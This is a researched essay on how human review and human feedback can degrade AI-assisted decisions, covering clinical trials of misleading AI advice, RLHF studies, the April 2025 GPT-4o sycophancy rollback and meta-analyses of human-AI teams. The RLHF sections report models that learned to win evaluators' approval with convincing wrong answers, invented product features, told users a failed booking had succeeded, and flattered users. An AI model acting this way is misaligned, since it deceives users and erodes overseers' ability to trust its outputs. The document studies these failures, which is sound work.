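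Participants rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with notes highlighting the relevant vital signs, or with both. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the researchers report that participants with the AI's predictions did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

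These percentages measure how well people's ratings separated emergencies from other patients. Suppose, using invented numbers again, that people without AI rated their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of three points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline would close it, so the ratings would no longer distinguish the two groups. A 120% decline would reverse it, so people would worry slightly more about the other patients than about the emergencies. The percentages don't show how many patients people misjudged, and nobody in the study was treating a patient.

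Misleading predictions did the most damage on cases that people handled easily without AI. People evidently knew enough to judge these patients, but the predictions changed their minds. Adding the notes to the prediction made no significant difference, and Ohio State University reports that performance collapsed even when the accompanying data did not support the AI's conclusion. The researchers' follow-up analyses suggest that people could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, and the researchers do not attribute the errors to laziness.

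The AI's average effect depends on how often it misleads people. If every case produced either a 60% gain or a 108% loss (the midpoints of the two ranges), the AI would help on average as long as it misled people in fewer than about 36% of cases. A hospital might still reject it, because better ratings for many patients may not make up for one emergency that a nurse would have caught unaided. For this reason, Morey and colleagues recommend testing strong, mediocre and poor AI predictions separately.

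The study included only 12 licensed nurses, too few to show whether qualified staff would have resisted the misleading predictions better than students did. Other studies have tested this by giving the same wrong advice to people with different levels of expertise.

### How much does expertise protect?

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Such physicians often read chest X-rays but have less training in it than radiologists. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong. People wrote all of the suggestions, but a label led half of the participants to believe that they came from an AI. The label did not affect anyone's accuracy.

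Among the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and another 28% were right both times. Among the other physicians, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. The rest of each group was right once, so radiologists were wrong in about 50% of the cases with wrong advice and the other physicians in about 62%.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a similar experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

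| Reviewers | Wrong after wrong advice |
|---|---|
| Internal and emergency physicians, chest X-rays | about 62% |
| Radiologists, chest X-rays | about 50% |
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 80% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists, mammograms | 75% |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 55% |

Expertise therefore only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. The best group in each experiment did 12 to 25 points better than the weakest but was still wrong about half the time. These figures include mistakes that people would have made without any advice, and the mammogram groups must have been small, averaging about nine radiologists each.

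The two experiments differ on whether experts are harder to sway or simply know more. In the mammogram study, wrong advice cut accuracy by 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists and by 37 among very experienced ones. In the X-ray study, it hurt both groups about equally, and the radiologists stayed ahead mainly because they were better at reading X-rays to begin with. They noticed the bad advice more often and rated its quality much lower, but a reviewer can recognize poor advice without knowing the right diagnosis.

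People with no medical training may be even more vulnerable. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians with an AI that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning in various ways. According to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the lay people trusted explanations written by a language model whether they were right or wrong, while the physicians mostly were not misled by the errors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the effect as fading "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training.

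This comparison doesn't show how large the protection is, because the two groups did different tasks. Lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians listed possible diagnoses. Trusting the AI also made the lay people more accurate on average, since it was usually right. Those who deferred to it most were the worst at the task without it, so deferring may have been sensible for them.

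Some medical training does not necessarily protect reviewers from wrong AI answers. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

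### Physicians who knew about the risk, or could check the sources

Training in AI literacy might help protect people who lack expertise in the subject, but it didn't make physicians immune to AI errors in one trial. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises the trial, in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six invented cases. They could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, which were randomly assigned to be either error-free or planted with serious errors. About 70% of each group consulted the AI, and the group with the planted errors did significantly worse. Because all 44 had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

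Another possible safeguard is to show reviewers the sources behind an answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology, most of whom had at least four years' experience after residency. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

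In 48 cases, a physician had the right answer and the AI had the wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these, or 65%. When they thought none of the passages supported the AI's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without proving the answer, and that physicians did not reliably notice the difference.

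The numbers are small, and the passages may not have caused the physicians to change their minds. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have rated them more generously. An experiment that randomly paired the same answers with good or bad sources would show whether the sources changed physicians' minds.

The published counts also allow a comparison with the AI alone, which was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%.

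| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right in the end | 577 | 31 |
| Physician wrong in the end | 67 | 61 |

The AI made the physicians more accurate, but their final answers were still almost five percentage points less accurate than the AI's. They corrected 31 of its wrong answers (34%) but replaced 67 of its right answers (10%) with wrong ones. By the break-even rule, physicians with those rates would have improved on the AI only if it was right less than about 76% of the time.

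Accepting wrong AI answers was therefore the smaller part of the problem. If the physicians had kept every right answer they gave up because of the AI, they would have reached about 85%, still below the AI-only baseline. To match it, they would also have had to accept more of the AI's right answers. The test may understate what they could contribute in a clinic, where they could examine the patient and look things up. It also used only questions for which the AI had found enough relevant material. But these were specialists answering questions in their own field, and trusting the AI too much explains only some of their mistakes.

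## Human ratings that rewarded worse answers

If a dermatologist accepts a wrong AI answer about one patient and a developer uses that judgment to train the AI, similar errors can become more likely in its answers to everyone else. This kind of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can go wrong when raters miss errors or prefer answers that agree with them. The best-known experiment on this dates from 2024, though other researchers have since disputed its set-up. The best-known real case is a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025.

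### Readers with three minutes, programmers with ten

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for approval makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or well over 3,000 words. In their programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem, 34 on average.

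Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork to judge the reading answers. Most were teachers, writers, editors and students. Each had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and the researchers had already dropped candidates who did badly in practice rounds. The evaluators were competent readers and programmers, but the readers had too little time to finish the passage, let alone check an argument against it.

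The evaluators' own verdicts did not train the models. Wen and colleagues did three training runs, each with a stand-in for human approval:

- **Reading, task-specific.** A reward model imitated people's earlier verdicts on arguments of this kind.
- **Reading, general.** A reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the better one.
- **Programming.** The model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot, evaluators had written only 2.4 simple tests per program, and this reward matched their verdicts almost as well as they matched each other's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

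The evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

| Training run | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

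Approval rose more than accuracy did. In the general reading run, accuracy fell by 1.8 points to about 50%, the same as guessing, and in the other two runs it barely rose. After the task-specific run, evaluators did worse than guessing, with wrong answers 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers.

Training therefore left the models about as accurate as before but made their errors harder for any later reviewer to catch. In the task-specific run, the share of wrong answers that a reviewer catches (d in the break-even rule) fell from 59% to 35%.

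Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so laziness doesn't explain the change. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the run, made more errors after training, so a few gullible people don't explain it either. The size of the effect is less certain because the last column of the table rests on roughly 100 questions per run, all of which both versions of the model got wrong. If one person judged each answer, the increases have a margin of error of about 13 points.

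Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers instead of one that imitated human approval. Accuracy improved, and approval of wrong answers rose much less. The training method was the same, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

### How the answers became more convincing

Before training, the reading model's errors were often easy to spot. It might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, or invent evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After training, it defended one answer throughout. It still invented evidence, but more relevant evidence, such as statistics, and it picked out real lines from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. Its reasoning also contained subtler mistakes about cause and effect.

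The trained programming model made fewer of the errors that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Its wrong programs were also more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one example, the untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set of tests, but its clear layout made the error easy to find. The trained model's program passed only 27%, yet it passed every test the evaluators wrote.

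Developers may not notice such a change either, because they also judge a model partly by reading its answers. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method based on a model's internal activity. It had spotted flawed code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance here.

### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) seriously challenge the experiment. They examined the code and found that the reading runs gave the models almost no chance to learn to answer correctly. The reward models scored the question, the two options and the argument without seeing the passage, and the model in training saw only about the first 480 tokens of it. In their check, GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of these fragments did not contain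 enough information to answer the question. A model in that position can only guess, but it can still learn to argue well for its guess. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the general reading run, but gave both models the whole passage, used a newer language model and added step-by-step reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

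This is strong evidence against the idea that ordinary preference training leaves accuracy unchanged. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because Chandna and colleagues did not have people judge the new answers, and the remaining errors could have become as convincing as in the original experiment. If approval of wrong answers again rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, wrong answers that people approved would still have dropped from about 24% of all answers to 20%, because the share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 28%. So training can make each error harder to spot and still leave users with fewer undetected errors.

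The programming run had milder faults. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat this run. In the version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the more reliable of the two, though it depends on ten students and a reward based on two easy tests.

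The LessWrong version also includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they hid the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice. Even if the reply is right, the reading runs imitate raters who can check nothing. Most real raters can check something, so the runs probably exaggerate what usually happens. All the models were small, with about seven billion parameters.

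### Shoppers who liked the advice until they saw the product

Later experiments in another setting also found that approval and quality diverged. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained a shopping assistant that could see what each product offered, while the customer could see at most the price. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and another from ratings given after the customer had seen a simulated outcome, such as finding that the television lacked the resolution they required.

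Then 200 people on Prolific each used one of the two assistants. They rated it, learned whether the product they had bought met their needs, and rated the assistant again.

| Assistant trained on | First rating (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Value of the choice | Regretted the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after an outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

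The value of a choice was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. People who used the first assistant averaged below 0, so they would have done better to buy nothing. Yet users' first ratings were about the same for both assistants.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines in more detail how the first kind of training changes a model's claims. When the assistant had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% after. When its information showed that the feature was missing or unsuitable, the rate of such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Tests of the model's internal probabilities suggest that it could still tell true claims from false ones, but that its statements depended much less on those probabilities.

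In both studies, a language model playing the customer supplied the ratings used in training. The studies are therefore good evidence of how training on short-sighted ratings affects a model, but weaker evidence of how short-sighted human raters are. The trial with people covered only ten shopping scenarios and did not test the assistant as it was before preference training, which is the AI-only baseline here. In simulated tests, however, customers' choices got worse as training on immediate ratings went on.

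### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model seeks people's approval, often through flattery or agreement, instead of improving its answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

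By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on 29 April and the longer one on 2 May.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data.

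Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The small share of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions, seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it.

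OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable figures and its testers' vague unease. It went with the figures, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' doubts were easy to discount because no measurement supported them. The new signal had trained the model to win the same sort of approval that users gave it in the trial, so their approval was not the independent evidence of quality it appeared to be. If users tend to reward agreement, a model trained on their clicks will probably also do well in a trial that counts their clicks.

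OpenAI is much less certain about the cause than about these events. In its first account, it said without qualification that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. Neither account describes training the same model without the thumbs signal, a comparison that would show how much that signal mattered.

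After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It planned to let users opt in to an early trial and to announce small updates more clearly. OpenAI made these promises within days of the failure, so they are not evidence that the new process works.

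User feedback also helped expose the problem, as it was among the signs OpenAI monitored that weekend. The same users who reward an agreeable answer in the moment may complain after several days of such answers.

### A controlled test at Meta

Meta ran a controlled comparison, which OpenAI's accounts lack. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that predicted whether users of the company's chatbot would give an answer a heart, or "Love" reaction. Meta trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to this prediction, and randomly assigned users to them.

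The version that gave hearts a moderate weight received 9.7% more hearts than the version that gave them none, and the version that gave them a high weight received 28% more. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Meta's scores for the model's helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose, and its scores for safety fell at both the moderate and the high weight. With too much of this training, the model began to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attract hearts but don't help users.

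Unlike OpenAI's explanation, this experiment makes it possible to attribute the changes to the user signal. But the helpfulness and safety scores came from other reward models, trained on expert annotators' judgments. So the experiment shows that users' hearts and experts' preferences differ somewhat, which doesn't quite establish that the answers got worse. Hearts are also a narrow sample of what people value, because users gave them to only about 0.1% of messages, often in emotional conversations or to say goodbye.

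### How training amplifies a rater's mistake

These cases suggest a common route from a rater's mistake to a changed model:

1. **The rater cannot see the error.** The reader has three minutes for a long passage, the shopper cannot see the product's features, and someone asking for personal advice won't know for months whether it was good.
2. **Style fills the gap.** The rater still has to give a verdict, so they go by what they can see, such as confidence, consistency, warmth or agreement with their own views.
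3. **The reward model learns the style.** It then gives confident or agreeable answers higher scores, even on questions that no rater has seen.
4. **Training seeks out answers whose errors raters miss.** Answers with obvious errors score badly and become rarer. Answers with hidden errors can score as well as correct ones, and sometimes better.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the last two steps mathematically for questions in which the user states a false belief and the model can either agree or correct them. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, then under the formula in the first section, the reward model will score it higher than the correction by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

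In an idealised version of training, the probability of each answer is multiplied by e^(βr) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. If all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers another, this gives

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × score gap)

With a 60–40 preference, each unit of β multiplies the odds by 1.5. The table shows a hypothetical model that initially agreed with the false belief 20% of the time.

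| Training pressure (β) | Model agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

Training has turned the raters' slight preference into something the model does almost every time. If raters had instead preferred the correction 60% of the time, the same pressure would have cut agreement from 20% to less than 1%. Preference training can therefore make a model far more or far less reliable than its raters, depending on whether their slight preference is for the right answer.

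Both directions occur in practice. Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief or challenge to a set of questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers from a model increased agreement with users on those questions and reduced it on the rest. The theory assumes unlimited rating data and perfect training, so real models may follow it less closely. This kind of training also can't amplify agreement with a false belief if the starting model never agrees with it.

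Ratings can teach a chatbot harmful behavior even when few raters reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of harmful habits. The chatbot learned to identify these users from clues in the conversation and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An average rating across all users would hardly reveal this. However, the users were language models instructed to behave this way, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would.

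Carroll worked on both this study and the critique of Wen and colleagues. The critique accepts that training on users' feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in real products, but questions how far the same happens with paid annotators, who work to guidelines and usually have no personal stake in the answer. Shapira and colleagues similarly conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because a rater who shares a mistaken belief expressed in the question will tend to prefer the answer that confirms it.

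### Mistakes and differences in taste

Lay ratings measure some things well, because readers are the best judges of whether they understood an answer, liked its tone or found it useful for their purpose. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators who follow a company's guidelines may miss what users want. Their reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later, although people may keep using a product that flatters them. OpenAI considers a thumbs-down a fairly reliable sign that something went wrong.

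Some ratings that look like errors also reflect differences in taste. A person who shares a poem and wants encouragement isn't wrong to prefer the warmer reply. After the rollback, OpenAI acknowledged that a single default personality "can't capture every preference" and said it would let users choose among several. Training one model on everyone's ratings forces a single answer to questions of taste, even when no rater has misjudged anything.

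Other ratings may reflect neither knowledge nor taste. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often answer rating questions without having a real opinion, or make one up on the spot. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The labels in a training set can therefore depend on whose ratings a developer keeps, though this result doesn't show which verdict was right.

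Showing raters what they missed and asking them to rate again can help distinguish a mistake from a matter of taste. In Liang and colleagues' trial, shoppers who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings lowered their ratings by more than a point on average once they learned what they had bought, so many of their first ratings had been mistaken by their own standards. If a rater knows about an error and still prefers the answer for its warmth or clarity, the preference is real. A developer may still decide that accuracy matters more, but it would be overruling the rater's priorities, and giving raters more information would not settle the disagreement.

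## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the main cases. The sizes can't be ranked against each other, because each study used its own measure.

| Case | Reviewers and their distance | AI-only baseline? | Main failure | Size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG marketing articles | Technology staff, outside their field | No | Harmful correction, according to interviews | 0.5 points out of 5 below marketing specialists | Weak |
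| BCG data science | Consultants, outside their field | Not on the same scale | None shown | 49-point gain over unaided consultants in coding | Strong for the gain |
| Professionals' memos | Consultants, analysts and managers, own field | Yes | Harmful correction, inferred | About 0.65 points out of 7 below the largest models | Moderate |
| Symptom chatbots | Members of the public, no medical training | Yes | Dropping right suggestions | At least 34 points | Strong, though the scoring inflates the size |
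| Biology questions | Novices, outside their field | Yes | Probably harmful correction | 18 points lower on one test, 7 higher on another | Moderate |
| Recruiters | Freelance recruiters, own field | Yes | Harmful correction | 11 points below the better AI | Strong |
| Job-test managers | Hiring managers, own field | No | Probably harmful correction | Hires stayed 6% less time per standard deviation of exceptions | Moderate |
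| Bail judges | Judges, own field | Estimated | Harmful correction | 2.4 points more misconduct | Fairly strong |
| Child-welfare hotline | Hotline workers, own field | No | None shown; workers resisted many faulty scores | Investigated 60% of underscored calls, against 30% of others | Moderate |
| Emissions figures | Online workers, mostly outside their field | Yes, set by the researchers | False acceptance | Caught 31% of rule-breaking values | Strong for this task |
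| BCG brand case | Consultants, own field | Yes, the AI failed | False acceptance | 14 to 25 points below unaided consultants | Strong, but only one case |
| Intensive-care ratings | Mostly nursing students | No | False acceptance | About 100% worse with the most misleading advice | Moderate |
| Dermatology questions | Physicians, own field | Yes | Mostly harmful correction | 5 points below the AI | Moderate |
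| Training for approval | Readers and programmers with little time | Yes, the model before training | False acceptance | 18 to 24 points more wrong answers approved | Moderate for programs, disputed for reading |
| GPT-4o update | ChatGPT users | No | Ratings that rewarded flattery | Not measured | Strong for the event, weak for the cause |

Reviewers did worse than the AI alone in six of these cases: the memos, the symptom chatbots, most of the biology tests, the recruiters, the bail judges and the dermatology questions. In four of the six, they were working in their own field. The IG experiment has no published AI-only baseline, so the same comparison isn't possible there.

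Which failure appears depends partly on the AI that the researchers chose. Reviewers can make a harmful correction only when the AI is right, and a false acceptance only when it is wrong. Harmful corrections were the main failure where the AI was mostly right, as with the recruiters and the dermatology questions. False acceptances were the main failure where the researchers supplied many wrong answers, as in the emissions and brand cases, though the reviewers there still did better than the AI. These differences therefore don't show that recruiters are by nature too suspicious or consultants too trusting.

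Many of these cases are also well known because something went wrong in them, so they can't show how often review does harm.

### How general is the pattern?

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They put the 370 resulting comparisons on a common scale called Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points.

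On average, people working with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the person or the AI alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They scored 0.64 standard deviations above people working alone.

The study's headline is easily misread as showing that people usually make an AI's output worse. But the baseline was whichever party did better, and in 121 of the 370 comparisons that was the person. Compared with the AI alone, the combination did better by 0.30, although the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) just includes zero. The results differ sharply between groups of experiments:

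| Experiments | Comparisons | Against the better of the two | Against the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | +0.30 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.53 |
| Person stronger alone | 121 | +0.46 | +2.20 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | +0.22 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | +1.07 |
| Published 2020 | 68 | −0.56 | −0.21 |
| Published 2021 | 107 | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| Published 2022 | 130 | +0.01 | +0.82 |
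| Published 2023 | 65 | +0.11 | +0.67 |

The results differ most between experiments where the AI was stronger and those where the person was. Adding a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation when the AI was stronger, but the two together did better than either alone when the person was stronger. The break-even rule predicts part of this, but it doesn't explain why the combination also beat the person working alone. For that to happen, people have to take the AI's advice selectively.

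These groups were not randomly assigned, so the tasks may also have differed in other ways. Using the better of two noisy averages as the baseline also sets it slightly too high, which exaggerates losses. This bias can't explain the gains where people were stronger, because it would have made those gains look smaller.

In decision tasks, people chose among options or gave a number, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as text. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. That difference may reflect the AI systems of the time more than the nature of creative work. On creation tasks, people with AI outscored the AI alone by more than one standard deviation, so the AI was often weaker than the people. In one of these experiments, people edited AI-written summaries of posts and raised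 their quality from 4.7 to 5.5 out of 7, but people who wrote their own summaries scored 5.8. Starting from the AI's text seems to have held the editors back. The best models in Merali's trial wrote better memos than the professionals did, so there is little reason to expect the same gain from editing those memos.

The average loss also disappears in the experiments from 2022 and 2023, which account for more than half of the comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues see this as a possible sign of progress in designing human-AI systems. Another explanation is that these experiments may have included more tasks at which people were stronger than the AI, since people with AI did much better than the AI alone in those years (last column).

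In a later meta-analysis of generative AI, the *AutoAnalysis* study, Vaccaro and colleagues again find a loss, using almost entirely different experiments. The loss is −0.35 relative to the better of the human or the AI alone, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. Only 54 experiments had measured the AI alone, and excluding eight outliers shrinks the loss to −0.20. AI agents searched for and read the papers and extracted the data. An agent built on another company's model checked figures from 30 papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes, but the researchers' own checks were small. The loss has therefore persisted with newer AI, although its size is uncertain.

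Both meta-analyses measure average performance. One referee of the 2024 study objected that organisations keep people involved in high-stakes work because they worry about rare, serious errors, which barely affect an average (*Peer Review Information*, Nature Human Behaviour). Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person who prevents such errors may be worth keeping even if the AI does better on average.

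### Reviewers who can't tell good output from bad

The simplest explanation is that reviewers lack the knowledge to tell right outputs from wrong ones. If so, they should reject some right outputs and accept some wrong ones, keep good suggestions only slightly more often than bad ones, and do little better when offered more money.

The symptom-chatbot trial fits this well, because people were hardly better than chance at choosing which suggestions to keep. The emissions experiment fits too, since a bonus made no noticeable difference. The technologists' edits at IG would be another example if graders confirmed that the edits made the articles worse.

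The recruiters' results are harder to explain by an inability to recognise good recommendations. Those who knew that their AI was almost never wrong could have done well by accepting every recommendation. For review to make the output worse in such cases, reviewers must also overrate their own judgment, or at least prefer to rely on it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Even people with useful knowledge can go wrong if they combine it badly with the AI's. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with or without the AI's own probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI saw only the X-ray. The researchers judged accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced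 chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, which made them more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Access to clinical history did improve their accuracy, so they had valuable information that the AI lacked.

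Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image. A simplified version of their model shows how these errors work together:

new odds = radiologist's odds × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b

Here b is the weight that the radiologist gives to the AI, with 1 as full weight. Suppose a patient initially has even odds of pneumonia. A shadow on the X-ray triples the odds, but the patient's history then divides them by four. That leaves odds of 0.75, or a probability of 43%, and the radiologist correctly decides against pneumonia. The AI then flags the same shadow, which adds no new evidence, so the estimate should stay at 43%. A radiologist who treats the flag as new evidence and gives it full weight triples the odds again and reaches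 69%. Even at half weight (b = 0.5), the estimate rises to 57%, which reverses the correct diagnosis.

The double counting can make the AI's advice harmful, but giving the AI too little weight would not do so alone. If the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's own, a radiologist who gave it too little weight would still benefit, because they would move in the right direction, though not far enough.

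If this explanation is right, an AI will help most when it has information the reviewer lacks. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Alex Moehring, who co-wrote the study, argues that a slightly weaker AI trained on separate information could be a better partner. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than people or AI alone, because their different mistakes cancelled out.

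A newer experiment gives some reason to doubt the model. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 Americans estimate the probability that people in photographs were over 21, then see an AI's verdict and revise their estimates. If people count shared evidence twice, agreement from the AI should make them more confident. But those who were already more than about 62% sure that someone was over 21 barely changed their estimates on average when the AI agreed. The largest changes came when the AI contradicted a confident view. Two other models of how people revise their beliefs predicted the results better than the type of model used in the radiology study. Still, a bare verdict on someone's age is different from a probability of disease, and radiologists may combine evidence differently.

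Knowing the limits of one's own judgment seems to help. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the radiology data by scoring each diagnosis as right or wrong. Accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more from the AI, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation of closer match. This is only an association, but it is what one would expect if overconfidence leads people to reject good advice.

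Double counting explains much less outside radiology. People using symptom chatbots had little medical evidence of their own to count twice, and the technologists at IG were not estimating probabilities. Double counting may have contributed to the dermatology results, since the physicians and the AI could draw on similar textbook knowledge, but nobody has tested this.

### When checking rarely pays

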